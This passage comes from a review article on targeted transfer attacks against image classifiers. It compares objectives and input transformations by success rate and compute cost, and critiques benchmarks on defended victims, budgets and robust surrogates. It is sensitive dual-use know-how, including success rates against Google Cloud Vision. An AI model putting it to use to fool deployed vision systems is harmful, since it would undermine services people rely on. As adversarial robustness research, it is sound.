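Clean Feature Mixup, which disturbs the surrogate's features, takes only 8% longer than input diversity. Block shuffle and rotation takes more than 11 times as long, and neither it nor the structure-invariant attack would have fit in the 12 GB of memory on Zhao and colleagues' P100. Both attacks use a lot of memory because they process several transformed copies together. ITDS uses little memory but takes a long time, which suggests it computes its extra gradients one after another.

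The extra time improves transfer somewhat. Combined with input diversity, ITDS averaged 61.7% transfer success on 11 unseen networks, compared with 46.0% for Clean Feature Mixup, but it took almost 14 times as long. Giving Clean Feature Mixup the same time, through more steps or copies, would show how much of the 16-point lead comes from the method itself.

All these times are short for an attacker with one picture, but they matter more to researchers who need to compare many attacks. Testing ten losses on four surrogates with 1,000 images requires 40,000 altered images, which would take about 33 hours at three seconds each. This may help explain why so many comparisons use one surrogate or a short run.

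### Stopping earlier and refining the result

The simplest way to reduce computation is to run fewer steps. When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the target-logit loss reaches 87% of its 300-step success rate after 100 steps, with a third of the computation.

A short feature-space refinement, which switches to a loss on a middle layer for the last few steps, can do better. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, the target-logit loss reached a 78.6% success rate on the same pair with 160 ordinary steps followed by averaged fine-tuning, compared with the 72.5% Zhao and colleagues reached with 300 steps.

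Refinement, which briefly changes the objective, also helped attacks from two weak surrogates, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, more than extra steps with the original objective did. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the success rate with cross-entropy never exceeded 0.5% in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but averaged fine-tuning raised it to 6.1%. From Inception-v3 to VGG-16, the target-logit loss succeeded 2.2% of the time after 200 steps without refinement and 11.8% with it.

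*Two Heads Are Better Than One* calls the overhead negligible, but the step count leaves out the gradients computed on masked pictures to weight the features. With 15 masks each for the altered and the clean picture, these 30 extra gradients would offset the 30 steps saved by replacing the last 40 of 200 ordinary steps with ten refinement steps. More masks would make the refined attack require more computation than the 200-step one, although the refinement steps need to run the surrogate only as far as the chosen layer.

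### S4ST and cheaper transformations

S4ST (Strong, Self-transferable, faSt, and Simple Scale Transformation) instead keeps the number of steps high and is designed to make each step more useful without making it much slower. The method has three parts.

At each step, the first part has a 0.9 probability of rescaling the picture by a random factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. S4ST shrinks the picture and fills the border with zeros if the factor is below 1, and cuts out a random patch and enlarges it to the original size if the factor is above 1. With a factor of 1.6, for example, it enlarges a 140 by 140 patch to 224 by 224. Enlarging the whole picture by the same factor would give the surrogate 2.56 times as many pixels to process.

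The second part flips the picture or randomly changes its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. The third divides the picture into a grid of six blocks and rescales each separately. Liu and colleagues timed these parts and several rival transformations over 900 steps, using the same loss and the same surrogate, ResNet-50, throughout. Success rates are averages over the 14 victim models.

| Transformation | Success rate | Time per image |
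|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.24 s |
| Input diversity | 22.4% | 1.44 s |
| Object-based diverse input | 58.1% | 5.11 s |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 60.0% | 1.84 s |
| H-Aug | 68.8% | 5.64 s |
| S4ST, scaling only | 58.2% | 1.24 s |
| S4ST, scaling and blocks | 74.3% | 1.31 s |
| S4ST, scaling and flips or colour changes | 76.8% | 1.40 s |
| S4ST, all three parts | 83.0% | 1.45 s |

Random scaling alone matches object-based diverse input in about a quarter of the time. The complete method takes only 17% longer than an attack with no transformation.

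The often-quoted claim that S4ST takes 36% as long as block shuffle and rotation comes from Peng and colleagues' earlier paper. They measured 0.41 seconds for S4ST and 1.14 seconds for block shuffle and rotation, also over 900 steps on an RTX 4090. In the later measurements above, the ratio is 79%.

Much of the change comes from the time both attacks spend running the surrogate. In the first paper, an attack without transformations took 0.28 seconds, so S4ST added 0.13 seconds and block shuffle and rotation added 0.86. In the second, the baseline took 1.24 seconds, and the two methods added 0.21 and 0.60. S4ST is the faster transformation in both papers, but its overall time saving looks smaller when the surrogate takes longer to run. The 36% figure is therefore specific to one setup.

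The comparison of success rates may also favour S4ST somewhat. Liu and colleagues chose its settings with a 100-trial search, while the rival attacks used established settings, some designed for untargeted attacks or much shorter runs. Changing the scaling range of input diversity raised its success rate from 22.4% to 36.6%, and combining two kinds of input diversity so that the attack could both enlarge and shrink the image raised it to 56.8%. Much of S4ST's advantage over basic input diversity thus comes from a wider range of scales in both directions.

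In their search, Liu and colleagues tested candidate settings on ResNet-50 with a basic transformation, such as a rotation, placed in front of it. This stood in for an unknown network, so the search did not use the victim models. The search took about two and a quarter hours on the RTX 4090, as long as attacking 5,600 images with the finished method. They used the same settings for other surrogates, including DenseNet-121 and ViT, so an attacker might not have to repeat the search.

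### When a generator becomes cheaper

Attacks that use a generator do nearly all their computation during training. Liu and colleagues report that training one such method, M3D, takes about ten hours and 50,000 images per target class.

If $C$ is the training time and $a$ and $g$ are the times per image for the iterative attack and the generator, the generator becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C}{a - g}$$

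images with the same target. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, and $g$ is small enough to ignore. Against S4ST at 1.45 seconds per image, the generator breaks even after about 25,000 images. Against an attack that takes three seconds, it needs 12,000, and against one that takes 5.7 seconds, about 6,300. These estimates assume that training and attacking run on comparable hardware, so they are good only as orders of magnitude.

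They also treat the results as equally good. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on ten target classes, M3D averaged 63.8% success over 15 victim models, including five trained to be more robust, while S4ST averaged 77.7%. M3D beat object-based diverse input (54.2%) and H-Aug (60.5%). Its main advantage over S4ST would be speed after training, and only for an attacker who wants the same wrong label on tens of thousands of pictures.

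Training time soon becomes impractical when there are many target classes. Training a separate M3D generator for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months on one graphics card. S4ST could make one altered image for each class in about 24 minutes.

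## How far the comparisons between objectives hold

Most of the comparisons so far use a few older convolutional networks, a perturbation budget of 16, undefended victim models, and target labels assigned more or less at random. Changing one of these conditions changes the gaps between the losses a lot, and occasionally their ranking.

### The 2026 benchmark without its surrogate

Wang and colleagues published the widest comparison in February 2026. They ran each objective for 300 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested the resulting images on twelve other systems: three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The table shows their averages recalculated without the surrogate, which they count as a thirteenth system.

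| Method | Published average | Surrogate only | Twelve victims | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Feature Mixup | 37.7% | 99.1% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Target logit | 14.8% | 57.2% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Logit margin | 14.5% | 56.5% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 13.3% | 97.3% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 11.6% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 6.4% |

In the published averages, the bottom four methods are within about three points of each other. On systems the attacker hasn't seen, the target-logit loss succeeds nearly twice as often as fine-tuning.

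Of the three methods that Wang and colleagues classify as manipulating intermediate representations, only Clean Feature Mixup supports their conclusion that this approach consistently beats manipulating the output logits. Fine-tuning does worse than the target-logit loss on all seven undefended victim models. Poincaré-plus-triplet doesn't use intermediate features, and by their own description it compares logits with the target label.

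Even that support is indirect, since Clean Feature Mixup disturbs the surrogate and is not a feature-based objective. The benchmark lists the self-universality attack, which has a feature term in its loss, in its table of input transformations. Excluding the surrogate, the attack averages only 3.4%.

These numbers don't establish the opposite ranking either. Fine-tuning's result depends on the loss that produced the attack it refines. Fine-tuning reached 97.3% on the surrogate and the target-logit attack reached 57.2%, so fine-tuning probably started from a different loss. If that loss was cross-entropy, the benchmark compares a refined cross-entropy attack with an unrefined target-logit attack. The table of objectives has no row for cross-entropy alone, so it doesn't show how much the refinement added.

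Wang and colleagues' results also do not support their conclusion that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones. In their table, the four targeted designs average 20.7% and the five untargeted designs average 31.9%. The best is L2T, an untargeted design, at 56.6%. The choice of transformation makes a much larger difference in this benchmark than the choice among the four lower-scoring objectives.

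### Why the target-logit loss often fails on its own surrogate

The 57.2% is odd, because an attacker with full access to a network and 300 steps can normally reach almost any target on it.

One possible cause is the surrogate's weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a library that distributes pretrained networks, because stronger data augmentation during training has made those networks more robust. If they followed their own advice, their ResNet-50 has different weights from the ResNet-50 in most earlier papers.

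The transfer rates fit this. In the benchmark, the target-logit loss reached 22.8% on VGG-16, far below the 62.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured, but 19.4% on Inception-v3, about twice their 9.4%. A simple mistake in the attack code would probably have lowered both rates. However, the benchmark also used smaller images and a slightly smaller step size, so the weights aren't the only difference.

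Label smoothing could be part of the explanation if the newer training used it. The technique trains a network toward a softened label that doesn't give the correct class all the probability. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that this changes the direction of the gradient, so that ordinary attacks often fail while attacks that adjust the direction can still succeed. That resembles the benchmark's pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the paper's transfer test used a very heavy smoothing factor, 0.9, and applied it to the victim network rather than the surrogate.

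Newer weights can't be the whole explanation, because other attacks fool the same surrogate almost every time. Clean Feature Mixup had a 99.1% success rate on it and object-based diverse input had 98.8%. Both methods originally used the target-logit loss, so if Wang and colleagues kept it, that loss can work on this network.

The logit-margin method fails on the surrogate as often as the target-logit loss does, even though its temperature and top-two-gap versions push competing classes down. So the failures probably don't happen because competing classes rise along with the target and stay ahead of it. The two attacks' success rates are within two points of each other on every system in the benchmark, which suggests that they share some setting that the other attacks lack.

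Heavy gradient smoothing is one candidate, since it restricts the patterns an attack can produce. Unlike the other three methods in the table, both methods do better on HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, than on any undefended victim. A smooth perturbation would be more likely to survive such a filter, although this is a guess.

Running the target-logit loss and cross-entropy on both the old and the new weights, with identical transformations, would settle most of this. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. Until someone runs one, the benchmark is weak evidence about how good the target-logit loss is, though it shows that the high success rates in earlier papers depend on the setup.

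### Targets that start low in the ranking

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the target's starting rank matters by choosing targets ranked from 2nd to last in the model's predictions for the clean image. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with their own losses, transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

The last two columns of the table compare these results with each paper's main experiment. The "implied average" is the success rate for a target of random rank, estimated by linear interpolation between the six measured ranks. (The table omits the 10th and 800th.) If the standard dataset's targets are roughly random, this average should be close to the 300-step result in the standard test.

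| Loss | Study | 2nd | 200th | 500th | 1,000th | Implied average | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Zhao and colleagues | 89.9% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 25.1% | 44.9% | 42.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Weng and colleagues | 77.4% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 7.0% | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | Zhao and colleagues | 82.6% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 38.2% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| Target logit | Zhao and colleagues | 83.8% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 69.8% | 72.5% |
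| Target logit | Weng and colleagues | 83.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | Weng and colleagues | 91.3% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 58.8% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Top-two gap | Weng and colleagues | 87.4% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% | 52.1% | 76.5% |
| Angle | Weng and colleagues | 92.4% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 66.3% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, which loss works best depends on how highly the classifier initially ranks the target class. Cross-entropy is the best of their three losses when the target starts 2nd and the worst when it starts last. The target-logit loss already leads by almost five points when the target starts 10th, so testing only the most plausible wrong label would have led to the wrong choice of loss for nearly every other target.

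Cross-entropy may do well when the target is the 2nd-ranked class because that class often resembles the true one, so the attack is nearly complete by the time the loss saturates. A target at the bottom of the ranking requires much more change, so early saturation hinders the attack more. Neither group tested this explanation.

The two studies report almost the same rates for the target-logit loss, but Weng and colleagues' rates for cross-entropy are 12 to 23 points lower at every rank. In their data, cross-entropy never has the highest rate, even at the 2nd rank. The gap is surprising because the studies share code and their results in the standard test are nearly identical.

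Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy rates imply an average of 44.9%, close to their standard result of 42.6%. Weng and colleagues' rates imply only 24.7%, far below their standard result of 42.7%, so the cross-entropy runs in their rank test probably differed in some way from those in their main experiment.

Their top-two-gap result has the same problem, because its implied average is 52.1%, compared with 76.5% in the standard test. The method is known to be weak early in the attack, but that should have hurt it in the standard test too, where most targets also start low. Its 23.0% for last-place targets therefore deserves little weight.

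### Ensembles with no relative of the victim

The easy ensemble test hid most of the difference between cross-entropy and the target-logit loss, because the surrogates included close relatives of the victim.

Zhao and colleagues made the task harder by using four dissimilar networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. They held out each network in turn as the victim and crafted the attack on the other three, weighted equally. The target-logit loss now clearly beat both cross-entropy and Poincaré-plus-triplet. Cross-entropy still gained a lot from the extra surrogates, while Poincaré-plus-triplet gained less and sometimes came last. Inception-v3 remained the hardest network to attack.

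Weng and colleagues found the same ranking with the same four networks, and both T = 5 and the top-two gap beat the target-logit loss. This is better evidence than the easy test, because an attacker seldom knows the victim's design. However, all four networks are convolutional, so the victim still shares part of its design with the surrogates.

In the 2026 benchmark, the basic ensemble attack has a published average success rate of 26.2%, but almost all of that comes from the four convolutional networks, with 40.4% on VGG-16 and about 99% on each of the other three. It never exceeds 0.9% on the four transformers and five defences. If Wang and colleagues used the four convolutional networks as surrogates, as in their untargeted ensemble test, nearly all of the 26.2% comes from the surrogates, and the average on unseen systems is about 0.3%.

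So extra surrogates don't guarantee transfer. In the same table, MBA, an attack that samples many variants of its surrogate, averages 24.5% on those nine systems. The basic attack may have had no random variation, since the benchmark's default is momentum without input diversity.

### Google Cloud Vision

Weng and colleagues repeated the earlier test on Google's image-recognition service, again with 100 images. They counted an attack as a targeted success if the service's list of up to ten labels included the target or a label with a similar meaning.

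| Loss | Study | Target label appeared | True label disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Zhao and colleagues | 7% | 51% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | Zhao and colleagues | 8% | 44% |
| Target logit | Zhao and colleagues | 18% | 51% |
| Target logit | Weng and colleagues | 16% | 51% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | Weng and colleagues | 15% | 53% |
| Top-two gap | Weng and colleagues | 12% | 42% |

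With 100 images, a measured rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 27%, and a measured rate of 7% with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The target-logit loss therefore probably outperforms ordinary cross-entropy, but by how much is uncertain. The differences among Weng and colleagues' three losses are too small to rank them.

Cross-entropy and the target-logit loss removed the true label equally often, so an untargeted test would have shown no difference between them, even though one produced the target label more than twice as often as the other.

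### Defended victims

Comparing objectives on adversarially trained networks is almost pointless because nearly all the objectives fail there. Weng and colleagues tested the target-logit, T = 5 and top-two-gap losses with object-based diverse input. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the target-logit loss had a success rate of 67.4% on ordinary Inception-v3 and 0.7% on an adversarially trained version. None of the three losses exceeded 1.7% across four surrogates and two adversarially trained victims.

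The benchmark's results are similar. No objective in its table succeeds more than 0.2% of the time against its adversarially trained network, or more than 0.8% against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the picture, or either of two methods that try to clean the picture first. HGD, a denoiser, is the exception, as the target-logit loss succeeds 32.6% of the time against it and Clean Feature Mixup 54.2%. A denoiser evidently doesn't give the same protection as adversarial training.

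OPS, an input transformation from the untargeted literature, seems to break this pattern. Its targeted success rate is 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where every other transformation reaches 0.2% or less, and 36.3% to 48.8% on the three other difficult defences. Yet it reaches only 26.0% on MobileNet-v2, an undefended network that should be far easier to attack.

These figures look more like untargeted success rates. In the benchmark's untargeted test, even ordinary momentum scores 40.6% on the adversarially trained network, and the only success formula Wang and colleagues print counts any wrong label as a success. Someone may have applied that formula to OPS on those four defences by mistake. If the true targeted rates on them are near zero, OPS's average falls from 37.7% to about 24.6%.

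### Smaller budgets

In the comparison with trained generators, halving the perturbation budget from the usual 16 to 8 sharply reduced the target-logit loss's success rate when the attack used a single surrogate model. The drop was much smaller with an ensemble of surrogates.

Targeted transfer is much harder at a budget of ε = 4 than at ε = 16. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks from ResNet-50 against three newer networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The best targeted attack, OPS, averaged 11.7% success at ε = 16 and 0.3% at ε = 4. The other six averaged at most 1.6% at ε = 16 and 0% at ε = 4. OPS still succeeded on 95.0% of images against the surrogate at ε = 4, so the smaller budget mainly hurt transfer.

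The listed settings give these attacks only ten steps, far too few for targeted transfer. The results show that a short attack with a small budget fails, but they don't show how well the target-logit loss would do at ε = 4 with 300 or 900 steps.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer small budgets because a large distortion can make a network misclassify an image even if the two models share no weakness. This is a serious objection to untargeted results at ε = 16. It has less force against targeted results, because general damage to an image may produce a wrong label but will rarely produce the one the attacker chose out of 1,000. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this by including targeted attacks at ε = 16 among their stricter tests.

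### Robust surrogates

An attacker can also choose an adversarially trained surrogate. In 2021, Springer and colleagues reported that training a surrogate to be robust only to small perturbations substantially improved targeted transfer, even from convolutional networks to transformers. Later work, mostly on untargeted attacks, found similar gains. In *Going Further* (2023), a surrogate of this kind raised the success rate on the transformer ViT-B from 3.7% to 38.5%.

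Two studies differ on whether robust surrogates help against ordinary victims. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four surrogate designs. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks against a much larger set of models. Both used untargeted attacks and measured how far the victim's accuracy fell. The table gives their ImageNet results.

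| Study | Budget | Better surrogate against ordinary victims | Better surrogate against robust victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 16 | Robust, by 6.3 points | Robust, by 34.9 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 4 | Ordinary, by 25.1 points | Robust, by 1.7 points |

The perturbation budget could explain much of the disagreement. At ε = 4, a robust surrogate is hard to fool even with full access. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain untargeted attack fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images at that budget, compared with 100% for an ordinary one. An attack that doesn't fool its own surrogate is unlikely to fool other networks. At ε = 16, the same attack fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time when computed on a robust Swin-B.

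The choice of attack also matters. From an ordinary ResNet-50, the plain attack averaged 6.2% on other ordinary networks at ε = 16, while OPS averaged 71.9%. Elaborate attacks can therefore make up for most of an ordinary surrogate's disadvantage. Fenaux and colleagues included several of them, whereas Awad and colleagues based their comparison on a single attack. Jiang and Chen's finding that input diversity helps ordinary surrogates but hurts robust ones also suggests that the comparison depends on the attack.

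Neither study resolves the question for targeted attacks, where the existing evidence favours robust surrogates. In the experiments on normalised logit calibration, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one raised the average success rate of the target-logit loss by about 21 points, although most of the victims were ordinary networks. Replacing the target-logit loss with cross-entropy at T = 5 added only about three points with either surrogate.
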